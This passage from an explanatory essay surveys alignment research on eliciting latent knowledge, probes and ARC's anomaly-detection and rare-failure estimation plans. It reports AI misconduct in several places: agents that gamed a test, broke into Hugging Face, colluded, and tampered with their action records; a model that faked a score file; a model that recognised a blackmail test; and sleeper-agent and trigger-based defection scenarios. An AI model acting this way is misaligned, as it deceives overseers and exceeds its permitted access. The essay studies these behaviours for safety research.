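| Task | Rise in human approval (percentage points) | Wrong outputs that judges accepted before RLHF | Wrong outputs that judges accepted after RLHF |
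| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Questions, task-specific reward | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The outputs were hardly more correct after training. The question-answering model learned to support wrong answers with invented statistics and more consistent arguments. The programming model wrote wrong programs that were harder to read but passed the judges' own tests. When the researchers rewarded correctness directly, the models misled people far less often, which suggests that the flawed reward caused the misleading outputs.

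*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, examined the code and cast doubt on this apparent small-scale version of the breaker's story. During training, the code cut each passage to 482 tokens (words or pieces of words), although the average passage had about 5,000. GPT-4o classified 86 to 88 per cent of the questions as impossible to answer from what was left. The reward model's input didn't include the passage, so it could reward arguments only for sounding good.

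Chandna and colleagues then repeated the question-answering experiment with the general reward. They gave both networks the full passage, switched to a newer model and let it reason step by step. Training now raised accuracy from 49 to 72 per cent. When they kept the newer model but cut the passages again, accuracy stayed near chance, although it no longer fell as the reward rose. The older model or the way it was prompted may therefore have contributed to the original result.

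The critique is limited too, because Chandna and colleagues repaired only one of the three set-ups and didn't repeat the part with human judges. The original study's first author told them that withholding the passage from the reward model was deliberate, because human judges in earlier work hadn't had the whole story either. Chandna and colleagues don't dispute that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead, and say that this has already happened in products trained on user feedback.

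Their findings change what we can conclude from the experiment about the paper test. In the breaker's story, the AI knows more than its raters and uses that knowledge against them. A model that has seen a tenth of a passage usually doesn't know the answer, so it has nothing to conceal and is more like a student who bluffs after skipping the reading. In the repaired experiment, the model could earn a higher reward by being right, and training made it more accurate. This is some evidence that human feedback works as long as graders have enough information to check the answers.

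### Models that study their graders

METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, monitored models' written reasoning during its tests and catalogued cases of reward hacking, earning a high score in a way the developers didn't intend. It concluded that the models knew users wouldn't want this and cheated anyway.

A more elaborate case followed in July 2026, when OpenAI was running a test called ExploitGym. In this test, AI agents try to break into software through a specified weakness and bring back some data as proof. Some of the agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to the news site The Decoder, OpenAI first said the agents did this to steal solutions to the test.

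Two METR researchers and Ryan Greenblatt, of the AI safety group Redwood Research, then spent six days at OpenAI and came to a different conclusion. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents meant to work alone found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Many of the agents looking for a way to cheat had been given tasks that were impossible by mistake. Within hours, the agents worked out how to produce the flag for any task.

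The agents could have submitted those flags and passed. But they believed an automated scorer would read the record of their actions and disqualify any agent that hadn't used the intended weakness. So they spent days looking for ways to make a cheat look legitimate, and METR thinks they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. As far as METR knows, OpenAI never included such a check.

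At least a fifth of the agents in METR's dataset showed a clear interest in tampering with the records of their own actions. About 7 per cent of the records contained false entries, though all the false entries METR found were small tests. Ajeya Cotra, who took part in the investigation, also co-wrote ARC's report on ELK with two others. In Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), she compares the agents to students who steal an answer key, then look for surveillance footage that could expose them and try to replace it.

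That comparison is very close to the story used to reject human feedback, in which an AI fakes the footage its raters will see. In both cases, the AI wants a good score and tries to control the evidence the score is based on. But METR found that whenever the agents wrote about altering their records, they wanted to trick the automated scorer, and Greenblatt (2026) writes in a summary that they "only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans". This makes the incident a doubtful example of egregious misalignment.

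Nobody yet knows whether human feedback caused the behaviour, either. METR agreed with OpenAI not to investigate how it arose in training. OpenAI also chose the dates the investigation covered, and the investigators had so much material that they relied heavily on AI agents to read it, and the agents were often unreliable. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* adds that the model mainly responsible was an internal prototype that the company never intended to release.

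Agents given impossible tasks had no honest way to pass, and the question-answering model usually had no way to find the right answer. Neither case shows how often the same models would cheat if honest work could earn the reward.

The incident changes nothing for a worst-case researcher, who had already rejected human feedback. It matters more to a typical-case researcher, who now has an example of AI systems that put more effort into understanding the grader than into the task. That researcher should probably expect to stop accepting human feedback at a lower level of AI capability than before.

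### From easy questions to hard ones

The first method that Christiano and colleagues rejected for ELK was to train a reporter on questions people can answer and hope that it stays honest on harder ones. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) built a test of this in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*. They retrained eight language models separately on 12 sets of questions with two possible answers, producing 96 models. Each learned to answer correctly when the name Alice appeared in the question and to make a systematic mistake when the name was Bob. On addition questions, for example, the mistake was to accept a sum only if its first digit was one too high.

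The researchers then trained a probe, a simple formula that uses the activity in one layer of the network to score whether a statement is true. In the main test, they trained it on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tried it on the hardest quarter of Bob's.

This reproduces part of the problem with the direct translator and the human simulator. On Alice's questions, the model's answer is supposed to match the truth, so a probe could learn to track either one. On Bob's questions the two differ, and only a probe that tracks the truth does well.

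Mallen and colleagues measured each probe by the chance that it scores a random true statement above a random false one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1. On hard questions, a probe trained to predict Bob's answers scored 0.53, and one trained on correct answers in Alice's questions scored 0.87. The best probe from the main test scored 0.79, so the share of the gap it recovered was

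(0.79 − 0.53) / (0.87 − 0.53) ≈ 0.76

The researchers report 75 per cent, and 89 per cent when the questions didn't also get harder. They could also detect most of Bob's hard questions without any examples of wrong answers, by checking whether the network's activity looked unusual compared with its activity on Alice's easy questions.

Probes in the middle layers usually followed the truth, but those in later layers sometimes followed whatever the model was about to answer. The researchers therefore chose the earliest layer whose probe had at least 95 per cent of the best layer's advantage over guessing. Developers could apply this rule using only easy questions with trusted answers.

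A breaker would call both the middle layers and the rule lucky facts about these networks. Critics of the paper test want to use this kind of luck. Probes also recovered a larger share of the gap in more capable models, whereas in the breaker's story honesty becomes harder as models grow. But the largest of these models had only 12 billion parameters, and the trend may not hold in larger ones.

The result also depends on how the researchers made the models unreliable. They mostly used a kind of retraining that changes few of the network's numbers. When they retrained whole networks, the best probe's share fell from 76 to 69 per cent, in a comparison that left out the largest model. A model that had spent most of its training learning to give convincing wrong answers might be harder to probe.

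The test also doesn't cover the bad reporter that ARC worries about most, one that reports what a careful person would believe instead of what is true. "Hard" addition here means adding larger numbers, which a careful person can still do correctly, so a probe that tracked that person's beliefs would have done as well as one that tracked the truth. Mallen and colleagues explain that they couldn't practically use questions that experts struggle with, because they would have had no correct answers to compare with the probe's.

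### Looking for truth without labels

In 2022, Burns and his colleagues published contrast-consistent search, a label-free method that uses pairs of statements differing only by negation, such as "the wall is cracked" and "the wall isn't cracked". It looks for a probe that gives the two statements probabilities adding up to about 1. A probe that always gave 50 per cent would meet this condition, so the method also penalises probabilities close to 50 per cent.

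As Burns expected, a probe that detects what an engineer would say about the wall can meet these conditions just as well as one that detects the truth.

In Mallen and colleagues' comparison, the method recovered 54 per cent of the gap when trained on Alice's easy questions, against 75 per cent for the best probe trained with labels. It recovered only 15 per cent when trained on all the questions, including the hard ones, as its inventors had intended.

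The method was also sensitive to wording. On one model, it recovered 67 per cent of the gap when all the questions in a set followed one pattern, none of it when the researchers varied the phrasing, and 52 per cent when they ended each varied question with the same standard sentence. The method also doesn't determine which end of its scale means "true", so somebody has to supply a few labelled answers. Mallen and colleagues cite a finding by Fabien Roger that some probes with random weights score well once somebody has chosen which end means "true".

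More encouragingly, the method rarely learned to follow the model's output, so its performance on Alice's questions was a good guide to its performance on Bob's. Mallen and colleagues suggest looking for a method that combines this tendency with the accuracy of probes trained on labels. The experiment counts against this particular search, but Burns's broader idea that networks have structure worth using remains plausible.

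### Models with planted secrets

Newer methods try to get answers in words. *Split Personality Training* (2026) describes two earlier systems, LatentQA and Activation Oracles, in which researchers train one model to interpret another's internal activity. Its own method trains an alternate personality within the model being studied, so the personality can use that model's internal states directly.

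All three closely resemble ARC's reporter, so a breaker would ask whether people could have worked out all the training answers themselves.

Researchers often test such methods by giving a model a secret that they already know. In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained a model to describe a word without saying it, and never showed the model the word. They recovered the word both by questioning the model and by examining its internal activity.

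Later that year, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, trained three families of models to use a piece of knowledge while denying they had it. One model tailored its replies to a female user but denied knowing the user's gender. The researchers then tested techniques for uncovering the secret by measuring how well each one helped another AI guess it. In all three settings, the most effective techniques relied on writing the first words of the model's reply and letting the model finish it, without looking inside the network.

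This is useful for auditors, but it tests an easier problem than ELK. These models could state their secrets but had learned not to. ARC's breaker describes a predictor whose knowledge doesn't fit human concepts, so no choice of opening words would be enough to reveal it.

The preprint *MechELK* (2026) reports a method that identifies hidden knowledge in 78.3 per cent of cases where a model's answer is wrong or evasive. Even if other researchers confirm the figure, calculating it requires already knowing the right answers.

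A method that finds planted faults may miss ones that arise on their own. Other researchers had built a probe that almost perfectly detected bad programs written by a "sleeper agent", a model deliberately trained to write flawed code when given a certain trigger. Wen and colleagues tried an improved version of this probe on their RLHF models, and it did little better than guessing.

"Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF" concludes that unplanned deception can be different inside a network from deception that was trained in deliberately. Another possible explanation is that the sleeper agent had learned to write bad code on purpose, while the RLHF models may not have known that their outputs were wrong. If so, the probe had no hidden knowledge to find in the RLHF models, and its failure is little evidence about ELK.

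### Words that a model hasn't said

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, studied Anthropic's Claude models with a tool called the Jacobian lens. For each word in the model's vocabulary, the lens finds the pattern of internal activity that makes the model more likely to output that word, now or later. The researchers compute these patterns by measuring how a small change at one layer affects the final layer, averaged over a thousand texts. They can then list the words the model is closest to producing at any moment, even if it never produces them. "J-space" is their name for the part of the network's activity that these patterns describe.

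The researchers also checked whether the model uses these patterns. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes a prompt about the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. "Spider" appeared in the J-space, although neither the prompt nor the answer contained the word. When the researchers replaced the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", the model answered 6 instead of 8.

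The lens has already detected concepts that a model left out of its answers. During an audit, Claude Opus 4.6 was supposed to improve a system's performance score but edited the score file instead. As it typed the false numbers, "manipulation" appeared in the J-space. Researchers had trained another model to sabotage code, and words such as "secretly" and "fraud" appeared in its J-space at the start of its response to ordinary programming requests.

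Another experiment shows that a test can miss a risk when the model recognises that it is being tested. Gurnee and colleagues put Claude Sonnet 4.5 in a scenario that gave it the means and a motive to blackmail an executive. It never attempted blackmail in 180 runs, but words such as "fake" and "fictional" appeared in the J-space. When the researchers removed the patterns for such words, the model attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs. It refused in the other 167, mostly on ethical grounds, so its good behaviour depended only partly on recognising the test.

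The J-space emerged during training without anyone designing it, and a worst-case analysis wouldn't have assumed it. It is the strongest recent support for the objection that the paper test ignores useful structure. If a capable AI had to think about tampering in words like these, developers could catch many dangerous plans without solving ELK in general.

The same research shows where this hope could fail. The experimenters gave a model a passage in Spanish and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space. When they asked what language the passage was in, the model said French, but when they had it continue the passage, it wrote fluent Spanish. Someone who relied on the J-space would have been wrong about the language, although the network was using the correct information elsewhere.

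The researchers created this mismatch themselves, but a breaker could base a story of failure on it. An AI that had practised tampering often enough might do it as automatically as it writes Spanish. Gurnee and colleagues accept that well-practised misaligned behaviour might bypass the J-space. The lens also finds only concepts that match a single token, so it could easily miss an idea that people have no word for.

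### Sorting the results

| Result | Reading |
| --- | --- |
| RLHF improved accuracy when the model and its grader had the full passage | Supports the blind-spot charge while graders have enough information |
| Probes trained on easy questions recovered most of the truth on harder ones | Supports the blind-spot charge, but people could still check the answers |
| The J-space contained assessments that models didn't state | Supports the blind-spot charge, though some knowledge bypasses the J-space |
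| OpenAI's agents tried to manipulate the evidence behind their score | Matches the story about human feedback, except that they were trying to fool a program |
| Judges accepted more wrong answers after RLHF | Partly matches the story about human feedback, but the model often couldn't have known the answer |
| Researchers recovered secrets they had planted | Settles nothing about knowledge that people can't check |

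An experiment can tell two explanations apart only if they predict different results. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a probe tracks the truth, a 30 per cent chance that it tracks the model's next answer, and a 20 per cent chance that it tracks what a well-informed person would believe. A clear success on Bob's questions rules out the second explanation and raises the probabilities of the first and third to about 71 and 29 per cent. Both of these predict success on Bob's questions, so trying more of them leaves the odds between the two at 5 to 2.

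To change those odds, researchers need questions about which a person holds a false belief. Mallen and colleagues describe sandwiching, in which people who know less than the model supervise it and experts mark the results. A probe that had learned to imitate the supervisors would fail wherever they were wrong. One that had learned to imitate the experts would still pass, so this approach can't test a model on anything the experts don't know.

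Researchers could go a little further by asking a model questions that nobody can answer yet but somebody soon will. For example, they could ask about the shape of a protein that a laboratory is about to measure, then score the answer against the measurement. That would test whether a method reports knowledge that people don't have at the time. It wouldn't detect a model that had learned to give the answer people will eventually believe, and it couldn't include tampering that nobody ever discovers.

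## What to do when a proposal survives, and when none does

If a breaker has attacked a proposal for months and run out of ideas, the proposal has passed the paper test. It may still have a failure story that nobody has found.

At this point Christiano would instead look for reasons why no plausible story of failure could exist. In the comments on *My research methodology*, he suspected that by then researchers good at imagining failures would have an algorithm of the right basic shape.

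### How much a pass is worth

A proposal that survives is more likely to work if the breaker rarely misses a flaw, and if many of the proposals were good to begin with. In the earlier example of a team with 200 ideas, 2 of them good, about 11 ideas pass and 1 of those works, so each survivor has only a 9 per cent chance of working. For a survivor to be more likely to work than not, the breaker would have to catch more than 99.5 per cent of the bad ideas instead of 95 per cent. If half of the 200 ideas had been good, a survivor of the original test would have a 91 per cent chance of working.

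Nobody knows how many flaws a real breaker misses. Wei Dai was one of the critics who drew a pessimistic lesson from cryptography, where some systems that were proven secure under stated assumptions have still turned out to be insecure. An informal search for failure stories can presumably leave bigger gaps than a proof can.

Christiano replied that theorists can usually describe such attacks beforehand. Although he is a layperson in security, he expected that he could take almost any practical system with a claimed proof of security and soon describe attacks that the proof doesn't rule out. He had written proofs himself that ruled out large classes of attack without trying to cover them all, and he wondered whether anyone had really expected Dai's examples to be complete.

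Christiano suggested checking this with SSH, a system for logging in to remote computers. Someone could compare the assumptions in a published security proof with a modern version of the software. They might find no important weakness, a weakness people already knew about, one that an interested layperson could have spotted with moderate effort, or one that only an expert could find with a lot of effort. The last would be the worst result for the paper test. Christiano, who had only skimmed the proof, guessed that people already knew of a weakness, and that if they didn't, it was because nobody cared enough to look.

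A fair version of this game would use systems that nobody has broken yet, since attacks are easier to predict in hindsight. But even if Christiano would win, the exchange suggests that a team that passes a proposal should list everything the proposal's argument assumes, because on his account attackers exploit whatever the proof left out.

### Failures that nobody can describe yet

A breaker could also miss a failure that nobody yet understands well enough to describe. Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argued in 2022 that many alignment plans, including ARC's, miss the hard part of the problem. He expects a "sharp left turn", in which an AI's abilities suddenly start working far outside its training while the methods that kept it aligned stop working.

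Soares thinks a reporter trained to solve ELK could be overtaken as the AI gains new abilities, and he illustrated this with evolution. In his analogy, an observer scans the brains of mammals as they evolve and learns to read them. The animals eat because they are hungry, and the observer plans to make them care about having descendants once they are clever enough to understand the idea. Then humans start to accumulate knowledge through culture instead of genes. Similarly, an AI's new abilities might not come from gradient descent, so developers couldn't easily use gradient descent to correct them, and the AI's concepts might become unreadable just as it became dangerous.

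Christiano replied that this was too vague to guide research. ARC already considers specific abilities that would work far outside training, such as making longer chains of logical deductions or learning by trial and error after release. For each one, ARC's researchers ask whether a proposed alignment method would also keep working, and they add any gap to their list of problems. Christiano also considered an AI that invents new ways of thinking. If the AI is aligned up to that point, it should try to choose ways that keep it aligned. It might fail. Christiano considered this a real problem, but he thought people should treat it like the problems future humans will have to solve for themselves.

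Another commenter objected that ARC was assuming that stating the problem isn't the hard part. The commenter argued that anyone who works only on failures they can describe will produce plans that ignore the rest. Christiano replied by imagining a cryptographer who wants to stop an attacker from secretly intercepting and altering messages, and a sceptic who complains that the real difficulty is that security is hard. He thinks the cryptographer is right to continue, because people learn about a deep problem by working on particular cases of it.

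He did accept that his method would be in trouble if someone had a good argument that plans will fail and nobody could turn it into a concrete story, but he hadn't seen such an argument. If Soares is right, a proposal could pass the paper test and still fail, so passing doesn't rebut his warning. The breaker can't use the warning as a counterexample either, because without more detail it applies to every proposal, as Shah's story with blanks did.

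### What to do after a pass

Dai also asked what else Christiano would do before letting an algorithm produce a potentially superintelligent system. Christiano said he would want a lot of work done before anyone used the algorithm where a failure would be catastrophic. At best, he expects convincing arguments that it is safe, rather than a proof, and some years in which people look for a failure story without finding one.

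As an example of the work he has in mind, suppose the company that trains a network to report cracks in a dam has found that its latest method passes the paper test. According to the argument for the method, the network will learn to answer honestly as long as engineers label at least 90 per cent of the training examples correctly.

Christiano would want researchers to prove whatever key properties they can, and to show how the method could fail if an important claim were wrong or if they relaxed an assumption. For example, they could work out what the network would learn if only 80 per cent of the labels were right.

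Researchers would also run experiments designed to make the method fail. They would look for inputs that make the network misbehave and make its training as bad as the argument allows. Here, they could mislabel 10 per cent of the examples, choosing the mistakes most likely to teach the network to lie. If the network then lied about cracks, the argument would be flawed, because it implies that the method can tolerate that many mistakes.

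Christiano would test the important claims one by one, along with other claims that rest on similar arguments. Suppose the argument that the network will report honestly on cracks engineers can't reach also implies that it will report honestly on the temperature inside the wall. Engineers can drill a hole and measure the temperature. If the network's temperature report was dishonest, they should stop trusting its reports about the cracks.

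When the developers measure the method's overhead and behaviour at different network sizes, Christiano also wants them to record how much the results normally vary and to look for plausible explanations when a result departs from the trend. Otherwise they might dismiss a warning as noise. Checking is easier when a method only requires models to be capable of a certain task, because one present-day model that can do it is good evidence that later models will be able to as well.

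After that, somebody still has to write and debug the code, collect the data and deal with differences between the training process on paper and the messier one that developers use. Christiano expects this applied work to take orders of magnitude more investment than the theory.

Some critics doubt that experiments can provide this kind of evidence in time. In a discussion with Christiano in December 2022, Gabriel Alfour of the AI company Conjecture argued that people are bad at getting feedback on the abstract concepts that alignment depends on. He also expected methods that work in the laboratory to fail in the real world. For example, an AI that can take notes on the internet might store knowledge there, where tools that examine its neural network wouldn't find it.

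Christiano thought feedback was easier to get than that. He said researchers could almost certainly study reward hacking in the laboratory in advance, and he thought there was a better than even chance that they could do the same for deceptive models if those became a problem. Researchers can also test the parts of a method before any model is dangerous. If a method requires them to understand a model's internals, they can check whether they understand those of a harmless model. If it requires the model to be unable to tell a staged situation from real use, they can check whether current models can tell. Christiano recommended methods that have no particular reason to stop working just when failure becomes catastrophic.

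Testing parts of a method early is a good reply to the claim that nobody can learn anything until it is too late, but researchers need to know which parts to test. In Alfour's note-taking AI, the network and its notes could be dangerous together even if neither is dangerous alone. A team should therefore test the whole system it plans to release, including any tools it gives the AI.

By 2026, Christiano also doubted that watching present methods fail would give people useful ideas about what to do next, as he writes in *Returning to ARC*. He thinks a model that tries to take over a government for reward could be doing much the same thing as one that hacks a company for reward, only more intelligently. So researchers may learn from experiments that a surviving proposal has failed, but not how to find a better one.

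### When every proposal fails

Christiano thinks he is more likely to end up with no surviving algorithm. When that happens, he tries to design a new one that addresses the failures in his existing stories, as he did with imitative generalisation.

If he can't think of a new algorithm, he rechecks the stories for contradictions, which can bring back a rejected proposal without any change to the method. If he finds none, he may add an explicit assumption about the world, such as the strategy-stealing assumption, and discard the stories that violate it.

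His last option is to combine the stories into an argument that alignment could be impossible. He calls this a second kind of "victory condition", because it might show what makes the problem hard and what people would have to assume to solve it. In the notation used earlier, where P(x, y) means that proposal x is safe in world y, a researcher could try to show either of two things:

∀x ∃y not P(x, y)

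∃y ∀x not P(x, y)

If every proposal fails in some plausible world, but not necessarily the same one, the worst-case problem has no solution. Developers might still succeed by finding out which world they are in and choosing a method that works there. For example, they could penalise complexity if honest answers turned out to be simpler than imitation, and use another method otherwise. If every proposal fails in the same plausible world and developers are in that world, finding this out won't give them a method that works. They then have to avoid building the system or find a way to change the situation.

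A long list of rejected proposals doesn't show that every proposal will fail, because the next one might work. Christiano is hopeful about finding some kind of answer because theorists surprisingly often either solve a problem or learn why they can't. For example, they haven't solved P versus NP, which asks whether answers that are easy to check are always easy to find, but they have learned a good deal about why it is hard to settle.

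A commenter on Christiano's essay quoted advice from Nancy Lynch, who studies distributed computing, in which many computers work together. She and her colleagues often look for an algorithm until they get stuck, then try to prove that none exists until they get stuck again. She warns against working only on the proof, since the task may be possible after all. If every algorithm fails for the same reason, that reason may be the start of a proof, and if the proof doesn't cover some type of algorithm, that type is a good one to try next.

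Alignment researchers can follow this advice, but they should expect less certainty from it. Lynch works on tasks with exact definitions, but an argument that alignment is impossible would depend on which worlds count as plausible. An optimist could reject the argument by denying that one of those worlds is plausible.

### Why ARC began to look for explanations

According to its research overview, ARC no longer pursues most of the approaches in its ELK report. Many of them had failed because a human simulator gives the same answers as an honest reporter whenever people can check. ARC therefore chose to design a new method that depends on why a network gives an answer as well as on the answer itself.

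ARC was also looking for a method that doesn't require people to understand the network's concepts. A *heuristic explanation* is meant to be a mathematical account of why a network behaves as it does, which a computer could find and use automatically. Engineers already use computers to prove that ordinary programs are correct, but ARC thinks proof is too strict a standard for neural networks. A heuristic explanation can rely on reasonable guesses, such as treating two quantities as independent until someone finds a connection between them.

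The Alignment Research Center's 2026 overview explains how such reasoning differs from sampling, which means testing some inputs and assuming the rest are similar. Suppose you want to know whether more numbers below 2^30 have an even or an odd number of prime factors, so you score each number +1 for even and −1 for odd and estimate the average. If you test 1,000 numbers and find 520 even and 480 odd, sampling gives an average of 40/1,000, or 0.04. If you instead assume that even and odd are equally likely and that one number's score is no evidence about another's, you learn only about the 1,000 numbers you tested. Your estimate is then 40/2^30, or about 0.00000004.

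The second calculation could be badly wrong if the scores are connected in a way you missed. ARC hopes that whenever such a guess fails, there is a reason that someone could add to the calculation. It calls this the no-coincidence principle, and a counterexample could be an obstacle to the whole approach. ARC is willing to rely on the principle because sampling has a weakness that matters more for AI. A deceptive model can behave well on every input in a test, and it would benefit if testers wrongly assumed that it behaves the same way on other inputs.

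### Mechanistic anomaly detection

ARC first hoped to use heuristic explanations to solve ELK. It describes the approach as searching for the reason behind particular correlations in a model's output. Suppose three cameras film the diamond in the SmartVault, and a model predicts their videos. On ordinary days, the model predicts that all three will show the diamond because it predicts that the diamond will be there. If a thief feeds the same false picture to every camera, the model still predicts that they will agree, but for a different reason. *Mechanistic anomaly detection* would raise an alarm in that case, even though the predicted videos look normal.

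Developers wouldn't need to train an honest reporter or find the variables that represent the diamond. A human simulator couldn't pass simply by giving believable answers, because the alarm would depend on what caused the answers. But much of the difficulty would then be in deciding when two causes count as different. Sunlight and a lamp may both light the diamond for the cameras, and a detector that treated every new cause as tampering would raise far too many alarms.

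In late 2022, ARC's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* divided the work into three challenges: defining an explanation formally, finding specific enough explanations of important behaviour, and checking whether a particular case happens because of a given explanation. It called the second the main technical risk, because there was no simple reason to expect it to be feasible.

One difficulty is deciding how much detail an explanation needs. A complete account of everything a large network does would probably take too many resources, so the search has to concentrate on whatever could cause a disaster. ARC calls this problem capacity allocation. *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* describes it as crucial for explaining anything interesting, extremely hard, and unsolved.

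### Estimating the chance of a rare disaster

ARC also wanted to deal with a model that behaves well in testing and waits for an opportunity to do harm. Suppose a model would cause a catastrophe on one input in a million. Developers who test 10,000 inputs have about a 1 per cent chance of seeing it happen. If people then use the model ten million times, they should expect about ten catastrophes.

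*Low probability estimation* is meant to find such risks without waiting for an example. A heuristic explanation might show that the model causes a catastrophe only when several more common events happen at once. Developers could estimate the probability of each event, combine these estimates into a probability of catastrophe, and train the model to reduce it.

ARC tried this on small language models. Its method did better than simply sampling inputs, but it didn't beat searching for inputs that produce the rare behaviour. Such a search would still fail in some theoretical cases, for example if finding the input were like breaking a code. The team then moved to theoretical work on simpler networks, as Jacob Hilton explains in his talk *Low probability estimation*.

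David Matolcsi, who worked at ARC for just over a year, became sceptical of its plans and explained why in *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, a series of posts on LessWrong. ARC drew attention to the series on its blog. Many of the objections in the post on low probability estimation are failure stories of the kind ARC tells about other people's methods.

Suppose an AI behaves catastrophically when a message is extremely untrue, extremely unnecessary and extremely unkind. In a sample of 10,000 messages, each property appears in two, and no message has all three. If the properties are independent, the chance that a message has all three is (2/10,000)^3, or about 1 in 125 billion. But unkind messages may tend to be untrue. If half of the messages with one property had a second, and half of those had the third, the chance would be 1 in 20,000, more than six million times higher.

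The connection between these properties is a fact about people's messages, and the model may contain no information about it. ARC answers that an estimate only has to be as good as the information in the model allows, since a model can't use a pattern in its plans if it has no information about that pattern. Matolcsi considers this reasonable but thinks it makes the estimates much less useful for predicting accidents. A model that goes wrong by accident usually contains no information about how often that will happen.

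Developers might not need realistic probabilities if they only wanted a number to reduce in training. An attacker would invent types of input on which the estimated probability is high, and the developers would train the model until it fell. Matolcsi finds this promising and thinks researchers could usefully try it with much simpler tools. But he thinks anyone who could describe a type of realistic input on which the model might misbehave could probably also produce an example. The estimate would also have to be very reliable, or training would teach the model to exploit the estimate's errors.

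A model could also choose a signal that no attacker would include. Matolcsi uses an old example of Christiano's, in which an AI behaves well until somebody shows it the prime factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that nobody has factorised. The AI can check the factors by multiplying them, but the developers don't know them, so any set of inputs they describe will give the right factors an astronomically small probability. The estimated risk will be just as small, and training to reduce it will have almost no effect on the AI's plan. ARC accepts that handling this case would need a more sophisticated version of the method.

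Matolcsi worries most that the estimates may be impossible to make. He imagines giving ChatGPT ten random words and trying to estimate the chance that it writes at least 100 words ending in "I want to kill you". The text could reach that ending in so many unlikely ways that he doesn't see how anyone could add up their probabilities. ARC might reply that it needs only the probability that a scheming model assigns to its signal. But extracting that number from a model that would hide it is another case of ELK, the problem ARC started with.

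These objections are strong against the plan as a worst-case solution. The RSA-2048 story is especially damaging because it is precise and ARC already accepts it. A developer with a more modest aim might still benefit from a method that finds some rare failures earlier than testing would.

### ARC's plan in 2026

*My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* (2025), a visitor's account, says that ELK made sense philosophically but was hard to turn into experiments on current models. By then, ARC had organised its work around a narrower conjecture, the matching sampling principle. According to this conjecture, for any network design and level of precision, there is a way to estimate a network's behaviour from its parameters that does at least as well as sampling, on average over random networks of that design.

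ARC can tell whether it is succeeding by giving its algorithm and a sampling method the same amount of computation and seeing which is more accurate. Its best example so far works on simple networks called multilayer perceptrons with random parameters. The algorithm starts with statistics about the inputs, such as their average and variance, and calculates the corresponding statistics for each layer. It estimates the network's average output more efficiently than sampling does. ARC has also helped launch a public contest to improve its algorithms for these networks.

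In the full plan, developers would monitor a network during training and record new structure as it forms. They would use this record to improve the estimator, which would calculate the probability of a catastrophe over the inputs the network is likely to receive. Finally, they would train the network to reduce that probability. The table shows ARC's progress on each part, according to its 2026 overview.

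| Part of the plan | Progress |
| --- | --- |
| Estimate behaviour from a network's parameters | Often beats sampling on random networks |
| Record structure during training and use it to improve the estimates | ARC doesn't fully understand a single non-trivial example |
| Handle real inputs, such as people's messages to a chatbot | ARC has worked on this very little but now has specific technical questions |
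| Define the behaviour to aim for | Perhaps the most neglected part, with no way to test ideas for years |
| Detect answers that look good for the wrong reasons (optional) | Nobody has stated the idea as an exact conjecture |

The last row is mechanistic anomaly detection, which ARC has mostly put aside. ARC's best results are on random networks, which haven't learned anything, including how to deceive. The dangerous structure would come from training, where ARC has made the least progress. Christiano says in the comments on *Returning to ARC* that ARC's methods can't yet explain even the simplest trained networks, and that explaining AlgZoo, a set of small ones, would be a huge milestone.

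This history suggests both a benefit and a risk of continuing after every proposal has failed. ARC has replaced a vague problem with one on which it can measure progress. But a good estimator for random networks would solve only part of the original problem, and the researchers could keep improving it without getting closer to an honest AI. The overview acknowledges this risk, saying that finding good toy examples of recorded structure would be a huge success and that continued failure to find them would be a "huge red flag".

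### Forecasts and outcomes

In 2021, Christiano guessed that there was a 25 to 50 per cent chance of finding an alignment strategy for which nobody could think of a plausible failure story. ARC hasn't announced one in the five years since. He set no deadline, so this doesn't prove him wrong, but it should lower the estimate somewhat. For example, suppose that a search that will eventually succeed had a 50 per cent chance of succeeding by now. An initial estimate of 25 per cent would then fall to about 14 per cent, and 50 per cent would fall to about 33 per cent.

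Christiano's estimate of perhaps 50 per cent for ELK was about whether a worst-case solution exists, which is even harder to check. No one has reported a solution to ELK, but one could still exist. Even a proof that one particular approach can't work wouldn't settle the question.

ARC's late 2022 post forecast significant progress within six months on defining explanations and on checking whether a case happens because of a particular explanation. The forecast looks too optimistic about checking. More than three years later, the 2026 overview reported that nobody had turned the idea into a well-defined conjecture, let alone found serious evidence for it. ARC did publish further work on defining explanations, but it still has no clear definition of "mechanistic". The post was right to call finding explanations the main risk. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano still expects that to be the main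 bottleneck and gives less than a 50 per cent chance that finding good explanations is practical.

In his 2021 essay, he also gave about a 50 per cent chance that no big theoretical insights were coming and that only empirical work would matter. He used this to argue for doing both kinds of work at once. He now thinks he underrated scientific understanding and that it should make up the large majority of alignment research, with a little effort left for fundamentally new methods such as ARC's.

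Christiano gives ARC about a 10 per cent chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. This is lower than his 2021 forecast, but it has a deadline and covers only one research plan, so the two aren't directly comparable. He thinks ARC's work over the next few years might reduce the risk of an AI takeover from, say, 20 per cent to 19.6 per cent, and he considers that enough to justify the gamble.

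He also expects to learn the answer sooner this time. If ARC's plan is going to fail, he thinks there is a significant chance its researchers will know within 6 to 12 months, some time in 2027.
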